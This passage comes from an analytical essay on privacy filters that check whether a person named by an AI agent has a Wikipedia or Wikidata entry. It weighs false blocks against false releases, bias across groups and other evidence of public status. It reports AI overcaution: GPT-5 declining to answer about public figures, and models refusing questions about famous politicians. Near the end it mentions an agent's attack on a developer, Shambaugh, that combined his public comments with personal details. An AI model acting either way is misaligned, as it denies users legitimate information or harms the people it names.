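Real groups are not always worse off on both counts. For example, female biology professors at leading American universities now have a higher coverage rate than their male colleagues, and therefore a lower false-block rate.

### How often real systems make these errors

We found no published test of an entry-based filter on an agent's writing. Researchers studying privacy filters for agents mostly examine whether a piece of information suits the context, not whether a person is public. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts the private information in a scenario into "shareable" and "unshareable". *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) looks for signs of inappropriate disclosure in a model's internal activity. Such filters address the permission premise, which the entry test ignores, but these studies don't estimate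 either error rate for an entry test. The available evidence comes from systems that do one part of an entry-based filter's task.

The closest match is *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026), which checked names from AI-written text against a fixed list. Żatuchin put 120 questions, such as who is the best estate agent in a particular city, to four commercial models, five times each, and compared the names in the answers with a list of 939 estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers from LinkedIn. The list matched 128 of 27,293 strings that looked like names, or 0.47%. Many of those strings were companies or ordinary phrases, so a fairer basis is the 1,876 that Żatuchin could attribute to individuals, of which the list matched 6.8%. A filter that treated only people on the list as public would have blocked the rest.

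This doesn't predict how Wikipedia would perform, because Żatuchin took whichever professionals LinkedIn's search returned. His lookup failures are more relevant. When he put the listed names into a simple sentence, his software never recovered 33.5% of the Dutch names, compared with 14.6% of the Irish, 5.1% of the Polish and 4.0% of the Baltic ones. It failed on all 67 Dutch names with a lower-case particle, such as "van" or "de". It also couldn't match names that began with an accented capital, so it scored one Baltic car salesperson as absent from 19 answers that named them.

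Lookup failures can push the false-block rate above the share of public figures who lack entries. If 60% of a country's public figures have entries but the filter fails to look up a third of those correctly, it recognises only 40% of the country's public figures.

If the filter doesn't detect a name, it may release the text unchecked. *Behind the Mask* (Mansfield, Paullada and Howell, 2022) tested three tools that hide personal information by inserting names into 32 customer-service sentences. Google's tool missed 51.2% of first names associated with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, but only 18.6% of equally common names associated with white Americans. Miss rates were lower for full names, at 12.1% and 6.7% for the corresponding groups in Congress, though the second group included members of no listed minority.

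At those lower miss rates, 6.7% for group A and 12.1% for group B, the invented filter's detector would miss about 63 of the 700 private individuals, more than twice as many as the filter exposes through wrong matches. Detectors have probably improved since 2022, but a designer still can't assume which group's names will be missed most often. In one comparison by Mansfield and colleagues, Amazon's tool missed Hispanic first names more often than Black or white ones, while Google's missed them less often.

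Wrong matches have been harder to measure for private individuals. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) tested whether search systems could find the right Wikipedia page for people in Wikidata who share a name. Each question included a detail that should settle who was meant. The best system for question answering ranked a namesake's page above the right one for 28.7% of questions about lesser-known people, compared with 3.7% of questions about the best-known person with each name.

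Everyone in that test had an entry, so there was always a right page to find. For a private individual, the right answer is that no entry matches. *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (2024) notes that researchers often leave such cases out and that its own test data contain none. Two widely used test sets also favour well-known subjects, according to *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025). A linker can therefore have an excellent published score and still match private individuals to celebrities.

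The evidence is better on which groups are most exposed to wrong matches. In 2021, the CFPB, the U.S. consumer finance regulator, warned companies that screen tenants and job applicants not to match records by name alone. It said mistakes were probably more common for Hispanic, Black and Asian people because their surnames vary less than those of non-Hispanic white people. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* lists this advisory opinion among those the regulator later withdrew. The withdrawal is not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The withdrawal concerned whether to enforce the guidance, so it gives no reason to doubt the point about surnames.

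Research databases have a similar problem with Chinese authors. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026) reports a precision of 0.953 for matching by names in the Latin alphabet, so nearly one in 20 matches was wrong. That test could also use other details of each publication, and a single sentence in a newsletter usually lacks such details.

### Bias passed on from the database

Kronk considers it well established that biases in databases like Wikidata pass directly into AI systems trained on them or connected to them, but cites earlier research for this and does not test it. *FactNet* (2026) describes a very large collection of facts for checking AI models' answers, and states that the collection inherits the biases of its sources. Of the people in it with a recorded gender, 77% are male and 22% female, and 52% of its subjects with a location are in Europe or North America.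 These shares of entries show that an imbalance carries over from one database to the next, but they don't measure how many more errors a filter would make about women.

Replacing the database with a language model doesn't remove the problem. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) describes a model that removes photographs showing a private individual's face from a dataset. Its instructions exempt well-known public figures "whom you can reasonably recognize or name". The exemption therefore depends on whether the model recognises the person, just as a Wikipedia filter depends on whether the person has an article. The model will probably recognise a film star whose picture appeared many times in its training data, but not a district councillor.

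Obscurity can also have the opposite effect and leave people less protected. In *Can Language Models be Instructed to Protect Personal Information?*, Chen, Mendes and colleagues (2023) told models to withhold answers about a protected group, such as Italian citizens, and to answer questions about everyone else. GPT-4 withheld answers for all of the protected people with the most-viewed Wikipedia articles, but for only about 60% of those with the least-viewed. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from 80% to 20%. Both models are old, but the likely reason still matters. A model can't apply a rule about Italians to someone it can't identify as Italian.

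In that experiment, the models answered by default and withheld only when they detected a reason to, so obscure people got less protection. An entry test withholds by default, so the same gap in knowledge leads to less recognition for obscure people instead.

Some errors occur even when the database has no gaps. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) analysed 156,486 responses from 14 models asked about 2,371 political figures. Each figure had a Wikipedia article in all six official languages of the United Nations, so most entry tests would have allowed their names. The models still refused to answer 3.3% of the time. Two Russian models refused most often about people born in Russia, while Google's Gemini, with its default safety settings, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

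Some of the refusals the study counted weren't censorship. Some models said they didn't know the person, and one asked which of two Michael Collinses the user meant. But the study shows that models can wrongly refuse requests about even very famous people. If an agent's operator also checks whether a person has a Wikipedia or Wikidata entry, the agent will have the errors of both the model and the check.

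### How certain a filter should be

Chen, Mendes and colleagues also propose combining the two errors in one score, the harmonic mean of the share of protected cases in which a system withholds an answer and the share of other cases in which it answers. If private individuals are the protected group, the invented filter scores 74% for group A and 45% for group B. The score makes the gap easy to see, but it gives the two errors equal weight. A filter that blocks 96% of private individuals and releases 50% of public figures gets the same score as one that blocks 50% of private individuals and releases 96% of public figures, even though the second exposes over 12 times as many private individuals.

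A designer can instead decide how much worse one error is than the other. Let *p* be the chance that the person is public in the matter, *H* the harm of a false release and *G* the gain from a correct one, with blocking counted as zero. Releasing the name is worthwhile on average if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. This gives the rule:

release only if *p* > *H* / (*H* + *G*)

If a false release does ten times as much harm as a correct release does good, releasing a name is justified only when the probability that the person is a public figure is at least 10/11, or 91%. In the invented example, 150 of the 176 people whose names the filter releases are public figures, so a match makes it 85% likely that the person is one. A match alone therefore isn't enough to justify a release unless the harm is less than about 5.8 times the good.

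When the chance is calculated separately for each group, a match is right 94% of the time in group A, which meets the threshold, but only 62.5% of the time in group B, which does not. A filter that applied the threshold to each group separately would release all of group A's matches and none of group B's. It would stop exposing group B's private individuals, but it would also block every public figure in the group.

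In this example, group B's public figures need better matching even more than better coverage. Even if all 100 of them had entries, the 18 wrong matches would leave the chance at 85%, still below the bar. With the existing 30 entries, the filter would have to reduce its wrong matches from 18 to 2 to pass.

The ratio of harm to gain should depend on the text. For a sentence about someone's gambling debts, a factor of ten may be too low. For a report of how a councillor voted, a designer might judge the harm and gain about equal, which would lower the bar to 50% and let both groups' matches through. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but writing them down at least lets others criticize the designer's assumptions.

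### Who bears the errors

A false release mainly harms the person named. The allotment society's treasurer would have to explain himself to his neighbours, and a correction might not reach everyone who had read about the debt.

False blocks are more complicated because some of the people blocked benefit from them. A scientist without an entry keeps more of her privacy but loses credit for her work, as Donna Strickland would have before she won the Nobel Prize. Officials without entries escape scrutiny, so when group B's officials are missing from Wikipedia, the residents they govern are worse off, even if the officials welcome it.

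A filter can also distort a text by blocking only some of its names. Suppose an agent reports on a failed road contract in Nigeria that a state commissioner signed with a federal minister's approval. The minister is much more likely to have a Wikipedia article, so the filter may remove the commissioner's name and leave the minister's. Readers could easily conclude that the minister was mainly responsible, even though every sentence is true.

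Operators are likely to hear about false releases, because the people named can complain or sue, but they rarely hear about false blocks, because a scientist whose name is blocked doesn't know that an agent tried to credit her. The filter's own records may also show few false blocks even where coverage is poor, because an agent that learns about people mainly from Wikipedia will seldom try to name anyone who is missing from it. Kronk cites an analysis in which AI models quoted or paraphrased Wikipedia in 58% of their answers to factual questions.

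### Whether blocking is the safe error

The main argument for blocking by default is that an operator can later release a name that was wrongly blocked, but can't make readers forget one that was wrongly released. The text often doesn't need the name either, since "the council leader" is enough for local readers.

The invented example supports this view, since 674 of the 824 names the filter blocks (82%) belong to private individuals. Under the decision rule, releasing names without a match would be justified only if a correct release did about 4.5 times as much good as a false release did harm. That might be true for a list of prize winners, but not for most texts that criticise someone.

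Critics of heavy blocking argue that withholding information also does harm. Noels and colleagues warn that overly restrictive regulation of AI could undermine freedom of expression and information. They are discussing regulation rather than a private operator's filter, but the loss to readers is similar if many agents use the same test. A cautious rule can also make a system less useful for harmless tasks. *ToolSmith* (2026) reports that GPT-5 declined questions about people's identities even when the answers were widely available facts about public figures. As a result, it scored below much smaller models on some tests.

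The best-known case of a name filter blocking too much came in late 2024, when ChatGPT stopped with an error message instead of writing certain names. Willison lists six: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The block affected the ChatGPT apps but not the API that developers use. Unlike an entry test, this filter released every name except those on a list, but it shows what can happen when a filter blocks a name without checking which person it refers to.

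Hood was an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had made up lurid claims. Blocking his name kept the app from repeating them, but also from saying anything about his work as mayor. 404 Media could not tell which David Mayer the filter was supposed to protect, and the block affected all of them. Zittrain, a law professor and a director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, complained that his name turned a "loquacious companion" into something as cryptic as a computer's crash screen (Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

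OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, according to Deccan Herald. Mind Matters relays a report that the company's internal privacy tools had flagged Mayer's name. OpenAI soon unblocked his name but left the other blocks in place for the time being. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* interprets the list of blocked names as a way to avoid nuisance legal threats. If that is right, the blocks mainly protected OpenAI and hindered people who wanted to read about a mayor or a law professor.

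Blocking by default is still the better choice when the filter has only a name and the text could seriously hurt someone. The case against blocking is strongest for official acts, where naming someone is more useful and the text often gives their office. A missing entry is weak evidence that a person described as a state commissioner is private, so the filter should look for other evidence before making the block final.

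## Other evidence that a person is public

If a filter finds no entry for a person, it could look for evidence in the text itself, a language model's memory, a social media badge, news archives, official registers or a human reviewer's opinion. These sources measure different things, and several have the same gaps as Wikipedia. They also differ in whether a misjudged person could find out and object, which matters because operators learn of many errors only from complaints.

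### Classifiers that read only the text

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small model that anyone can download and run on a laptop. It marks personal details in a text under eight labels so that other software can mask or remove them. One label, "private_person", covers the names, usernames and handles of private people. The model doesn't look anything up, so whether it marks a name depends on its training and the surrounding words.

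The label suggests that the model already separates private people from public ones. OpenAI's announcement claims that the model is better at distinguishing public information from information about private individuals. An earlier document, OpenAI (2025), describes an internal tool of the same name that could tell an official business address from a private person's contact details.

The published evaluation doesn't test whether the model can tell public people from private ones. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report an F1 score of 0.96 on their main benchmark, a large set of synthetic texts. F1 combines the share of marked details that were right with the share of all personal details that the model found. But they counted every first name, surname, title and username in the benchmark as a private person's, so a model that marked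 every name would do well on that part.

They also warn that the model may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, and may mark public entities as private when the context is ambiguous. The first error would release a private person's name, and the second would block a public figure's. In an example on the model's Hugging Face page, the model labels the name in a sentence beginning "My name is Harry Potter" as a private person's, with a score of 0.999995 (OpenAI). That label is defensible, since someone who introduces himself this way is probably not the fictional character, but it suggests that phrasing can outweigh a name's fame.

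The nearest thing to a test on public figures comes from Uppala (2026), who was not setting out to test them. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala ran the model on 32 benchmarks in 14 languages. Names were its weakest category, with an average F1 of 0.40 compared with 0.78 for email addresses. One group of benchmarks, MultiCoNER, uses encyclopedic text. In the English version, where all the labelled entities are people's names, the model found only 28% of them. Uppala counts the other 72% as misses and attributes them to the unfamiliar type of text. But many people named in encyclopedic text are public figures, and a filter for private people should leave their names alone, so some of these misses may be correct decisions.

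Good judgement about who is a public figure can't explain all of the model's low scores. Its F1 on the same type of text was 0.03 in Ukrainian and 0.04 in Farsi, and it is hard to believe that it recognises public figures better in those languages than in English. Somebody would have to label the people in the benchmark as public or private to separate good judgement from failure.

A designer could also train the model further on such labels. De Bourcy and colleagues did something similar with synthetic medical consultations and legal questions in which only details about the person asking counted as private. Training on 10% of the available examples raised F1 from 0.545 to 0.962. Part of the gain came from learning unusual types of account number, but the result suggests the model can learn to treat people in a text differently according to their role. The designer would still need a source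 of labels, and a model trained on labels produced from Wikipedia entries would learn Wikipedia's gaps.

The model could also have trouble with a long article that introduces someone as a minister and then uses only her surname. In tests where an early sentence explained what a later code word stood for, the model found fewer of the private details as the explanation got further away. Those tests used items such as account numbers rather than public roles.

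### What a language model remembers

A designer could instead test whether a large language model has learned about the person. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) tested eight models on 100 people with extensive Wikipedia coverage and 100 invented names. The models completed statements about 50 details, such as date of birth, occupation and eye colour. The study worded each statement in several ways and measured confidence by how strongly a model's answers converged on one value. Most models were clearly more confident about the famous people, though the difference was small for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B.

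This comparison was easy because every famous person had an entry and the others did not exist. A filter has to distinguish between real people, such as a councillor and an electrician. When Staufer and Morehouse tried GPT-4o on 303 residents of the European Union, its confidence was generally between its levels for the two earlier groups, but the distribution had both a low and a high peak. In some cases, it was about as confident about an ordinary person as about a celebrity.

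Some of this confidence may come from details that a model can guess from a name. GPT-4o was right about sex or gender for 94% of the participants who checked it, and about native language for 77%, but it gave the correct occupation for only 2 of the 30 who checked that. Occupation is much more useful to a filter than native language. The models were also sometimes confident and wrong, repeatedly describing people as ambidextrous. A filter that uses a model's memory should query the model about offices or published works and check the answers against another record.

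It is uncertain how much a model's memory adds to the evidence from Wikipedia. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that, across 78 questions, models' recognition of a subject correlated at 0.77 with views of its English Wikipedia article and at 0.50 with its number of sitelinks. Sitelinks added nothing once the analysis included page views. Not all of the subjects were people, but a filter based on memory might behave much like one with a page-view threshold and favour entertainers over judges.

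Page views are a proxy for how much text about someone a model was trained on. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that how often two subjects appear together in the training text better predicts whether a model can recall a fact connecting them than page views do, even for models trained on more than Wikipedia. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also treats recall as depending on model size and how common a topic is, and cites earlier evidence of geographic bias. An official whom English-language sites rarely mention is therefore likely to be missing from both English Wikipedia and what a model can recall.

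Some evidence suggests that models store more information than Wikipedia covers. *Same question, different history* (2026) examined which historical figures models credit when asked the same question in different languages. The figures included Antonio Meucci and Alexander Popov, rival claimants to the invention of the telephone and radio. How often a model named someone correlated only weakly (0.20) with the size of that person's Wikipedia article in the language of the question. Even after accounting for article size, models named a person more often when asked in that person's own language. A filter might therefore get a better answer about Malabika Banerjee, the invented district official, by asking in Bengali. But the evidence comes from historical figures with Wikipedia articles, so it doesn't show that models have information about living officials without them.

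The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often give fluent but false answers about rarely mentioned subjects instead of expressing uncertainty. If a filter treated any detailed answer about a person as proof of fame, it could classify a private person as public because a model had invented a career for them.

People who discover such an error can do little about it. Staufer and Morehouse built a tool that lets people see what a model associates with their name, and 72% of participants said they would want models to erase or correct personal data about them. However, methods for removing information from a model still work poorly at scale, and it is hard to verify that they worked. An operator can also change who counts as public by switching to a newer model.

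### Badges, news and registers

*Examining the Feasibility of Off-the-Shelf Algorithms for Masking Directly Identifiable Information* (Dorn, Nobles and colleagues, 2020) relied on Twitter's verified badge to decide who was a public figure. The researchers wanted to mark the names of private people in 709 English-language tweets, but they found it hard to decide who was public because a mayor, for example, is less recognisable than a national politician. At the time, the badge meant that Twitter considered an account to be of public interest.

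Twitter's old verification badge covered only people with accounts, and a filter still had to match a name in a text to the right account. In 2023, Twitter, now called X, removed most of the old badges and gave the blue tick to paying subscribers. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began selling badges in the same year and checks buyers' identity documents. An electrician could pass that check without being a public figure. X also has a grey badge for governments and officials, which is better evidence of a public role.

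A filter built on the blue badge in 2020 could have kept running after the change, while its results depended more and more on who had paid. The meaning of any outside signal can change like this, so a designer needs to check it from time to time. Dorn and colleagues also suggested linking names to a knowledge base to find well-known people who need no masking, which in effect tests whether a person has an entry.

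Counting news reports could identify some people sooner than Wikipedia does. Jeffrey Chiesa, New Jersey's attorney general, had more than 31,000 mentions before he had a Wikipedia article. A count over the past year would also fall after someone left public life, whereas notability on Wikipedia is permanent. But a raw count measures attention, so it could also classify crime victims as public figures when their cases are widely reported.

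Counting news reports about a person leaves many of the same gaps as Wikipedia, because Wikipedia relies heavily on the press. The mayor of a town without a newspaper may have neither an article nor any reports to count. As with Wikipedia, a search of news archives can also confuse people who share a name. Checking how the reports describe the person would help. Three reports that call someone the state's health commissioner are better evidence of a public role than 300 about an accident he survived.

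Official registers list who holds public office, so they are the best alternative for texts about official acts. An up-to-date list of Nigerian state commissioners would identify the commissioner in the road-contract example even if no volunteer had written about him. A complete list also has no gender gap in coverage, although it may show that few women hold the office.

Registers also have limits. Few countries publish a full list of officials, and such lists leave out singers, campaigners and most business leaders. Company registers cover some business leaders, but they also include people who run one-person firms and must register by law, whether or not they want a public role. Longer registers also produce more false matches by name. The dataset of elected French representatives covers more than 900,000 people because it includes former office-holders, and many private citizens are likely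 to share a full name with someone in it. The filter should therefore match the office and the place as well as the name.

### Human judgement

Human reviewers can weigh evidence that no register covers, but they also find borderline cases hard. Riabi, Mahamdi and colleagues (2024), in *Cloaked Classifiers*, prepared a collection of extremist posts in English, French and Arabic for other researchers. They replaced private people's names and kept those of public figures, among whom they counted politicians, journalists and authors. For "influencers", they considered follower counts, social media presence and appearances in mainstream media.

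These rules didn't settle whether scholars, lesser-known authors or journalists at small news sites counted as public. The word "mainstream" could also be subjective, because an outlet may be well known only within its own circle. When in doubt, the team replaced the name, much like a filter that blocks by default. One annotator per language made the decisions. The team discussed difficult cases but didn't measure how often a second annotator would have agreed.

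In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement over personal details rather than public status. They asked 85 people to redact parts of documents. The participants redacted 89.4% of the details labelled as always sensitive, such as passwords, and 47.7% of those whose sensitivity was labelled as depending on context. Some removed nearly all the context-dependent details and others hardly any. Two reviewers could therefore treat the same person very differently unless the operator gave them written rules.

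The table compares these kinds of evidence with an entry.

| Evidence | What it measures | Gaps shared with Wikipedia | Could a misjudged person find out and object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | Coverage that a volunteer found and used | n/a | Anyone can read the article and propose changes, but its subject has no general right to deletion |
| Privacy Filter | How private a name seems from the wording | Probably poorly represented languages | Anyone can run the model, but changing its decision takes retraining |
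| Model memory | How much a model absorbed about someone | Obscure people, especially outside English | Anyone can question the model, but few can correct it |
| Paid badge | Mainly a subscription | Few, since almost anyone can buy one | The holder can cancel it, but a private namesake can't |
| News count | Press attention | People and places the press neglects | The reports are visible but hard to change |
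| Official register | Office held | Few for the offices it covers | The authority can correct a mistake |
| Human reviewer | The reviewer's judgement | Anything the reviewer can't find or doesn't know | Only if the operator offers an appeal |

### A minister's vote and a minister's home address

If all this evidence indicates that someone is a government minister, an agent should be able to report how she voted, but normally not where she lives. Evidence about the person alone can't distinguish these two statements, so a filter has to read the whole statement to test the permission premise.

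Riabi and colleagues followed this approach when they kept public figures' names but removed their phone numbers and addresses. In one post, the writer published an academic's work email address and phone number to incite harassment over the academic's political beliefs. The team removed both, although the academic was somewhat public and the same details would usually be harmless on a university's staff page.

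De Bourcy and colleagues mention an internal version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that labels private addresses separately from public ones, such as an official state residence. They give no results for it. Designers can't change the released version's policy through a setting, so they would have to train the model to make this distinction.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave a more general answer in 2004 with her theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether information is shared in line with the norms of the setting it came from. Judging this requires knowing whom the information is about, who shares it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. A patient expects a doctor to share a diagnosis with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. Brynjólfsson and colleagues similarly contrast a phone number in a public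 directory with one in a medical record.

Parliament publishes the minister's vote so that citizens can judge her, and an agent's report of it serves the same purpose. Her neighbours know her address because they live nearby, and publishing it to every reader would break the norms under which they learned it. Publishing it could be justified if she had claimed an allowance for a house where she never lived, though naming the town might be enough.

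Contextual integrity also explains what was wrong with the attack on Shambaugh. Other developers could fairly use his public comments on GitHub to criticise how he handled the agent's request. The attack took those comments out of the setting where he wrote them by combining them with personal information from elsewhere to speculate about his insecurities.

The theory is hard to apply in a filter because it depends on where each fact came from, which a finished sentence seldom shows. An operator could require the agent to record its source for every claim and give that record to the filter, but the agent might record a source incorrectly.

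People also disagree about the norms, as the 85 participants did. Brynjólfsson and colleagues avoid settling these disagreements by basing their score mainly on details that are always sensitive. With few exceptions, a system gains nothing for removing a context-dependent detail and loses points only if it removes that detail imprecisely. Privacy Filter's score of 0.58 out of 1 and the leading general models' average of 0.71 are therefore weak evidence of how well they judge context. On a smaller set of documents, the leading models averaged 0.81 and the participants' pooled decisions scored 0.77, but these scores have the same limitation.

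A setting's norms can also protect wrongdoing. Officials may expect their colleagues to keep expense claims confidential, even when a claim is fraudulent. Nissenbaum's theory allows a disclosure that breaks these norms if it serves the setting's purposes and wider values better than secrecy would. Judging whether it does is close to judging whether the disclosure is in the public interest. Editors and judges often disagree about that, and a filter has no better way to decide.

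Running time is a smaller obstacle. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) measured a workflow that turned résumés into profiles. Its fastest reliable detector typically took 13.48 milliseconds to find personal data, while the language model took 9,120 milliseconds to write the profile. If judging a text took as long as writing that profile, it would add about nine seconds. That delay is tolerable before an agent publishes a blog post, but slow for thousands of short messages.

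A designer could approximate the theory with fixed categories. The filter would release official acts once it had confirmed that the person held the office, and block home addresses, illnesses and family matters for everyone. It would send other statements to a reviewer or weigh their likely harm against their benefit. These categories would sometimes give the wrong result, because a head of government's illness can be legitimate news, but they would block most disclosures that a person's public role doesn't justify.

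### Repairs to the entry test

The simplest way to improve the entry test without replacing it is to search several language editions of Wikipedia, which would find Banerjee's Bengali article but also produce more name collisions. The filter should use the additional editions to find people, not to measure fame, because David Woodard's 335 articles came largely from a coordinated campaign.

If roles had dates, the filter could release texts about what Ruth Ellingham, the invented rail inspector, did in office and block texts about her later divorce. Official registers could supply many of the dates that Wikidata lacks, if they keep records of former officials.

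The filter should also discount articles that people wrote about themselves. The warning tags that Wikipedia's editors add are a better way to identify these articles than a classifier, because most of the articles a classifier flags could be false alarms.

Human review of unmatched names is slow. In the invented example of 1,000 people, the filter blocked 824 names, 150 of which belonged to public figures. At three minutes each, reviewing all 824 would take about 41 hours. Reviewing only people whom the text describes as holding an office or another public role would be much quicker, but it would miss public figures whose role the text doesn't mention.

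Reviewing only unmatched names also can't reduce false releases. All 26 private individuals whose names the filter released in the example had been matched to somebody's entry, so the reviewer would never see them. An operator with limited time should spend some of it on matched names, starting with common names in texts that could do serious harm.

Audits can find errors that the designer didn't anticipate. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) describes tests of a tool that removes names and signs of race from case files before prosecutors decide on charges. The first version left at least one sign of race in 30.0% of cases. For example, it missed abbreviations such as "W/F" (for a white woman) and some clues in foreign languages. The developers then revised the tool's instructions to cover them.

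To check an entry test, an auditor could take a complete list of office-holders from a source other than Wikidata, write a sentence about each person's official work and count how many names the filter blocks. The auditor should report the rate separately for women and men, and by country, language and level of office.

To measure false releases without exposing real private individuals, an auditor can write texts about invented people with common names from several naming traditions. Wang and Song used a similar method with celebrities' names. The samples need to be fairly large, because if the filter released 8 of 400 private names, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%. The operator should repeat the audit after changing the detector or the linker, or after installing a new copy of Wikipedia.

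### Why keep an entry test

One reason to keep checking entries is that a program can search a stored copy of Wikipedia or Wikidata almost instantly, and its operator needs no licence for a news archive. The filter must detect names first, but in *Redacting Personal Data* the fastest reliable detector added only 0.15% to the time the language model took. Simpler pattern rules were faster but missed every name that wasn't already on a list.

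A stronger reason to prefer Wikipedia is that its articles and most of their histories are public, which let researchers measure its gender gap and follow its deletion disputes. Nobody outside OpenAI can study Privacy Filter's training data in the same way, because part of it is internal. A designer may reasonably prefer a source with large, known gaps to one whose gaps outsiders can find only by trial and error, because known gaps are easier to compensate for.

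An operator can also explain the test to someone who complains by showing them which article the filter found. Often the person can see at once that the article is about somebody else, whereas a classifier's score of 0.97 gives them nothing comparable to dispute.

Finally, entries are fairly easy to correct. An editor can add the date an official left office, and every filter that checks the live site can use it immediately. Correction doesn't help when the entry is accurate but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong, as in Ellingham's case, so the operator also needs its own way to overrule an entry.

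The people affected can use these advantages only if they know about the test, so an operator should publish the rule and explain how to challenge a decision. The operator should also keep a record of blocked names, since people rarely learn that their names were wrongly blocked. That record would mostly list private people, so the operator should restrict access to it and delete old entries once auditors have used them.
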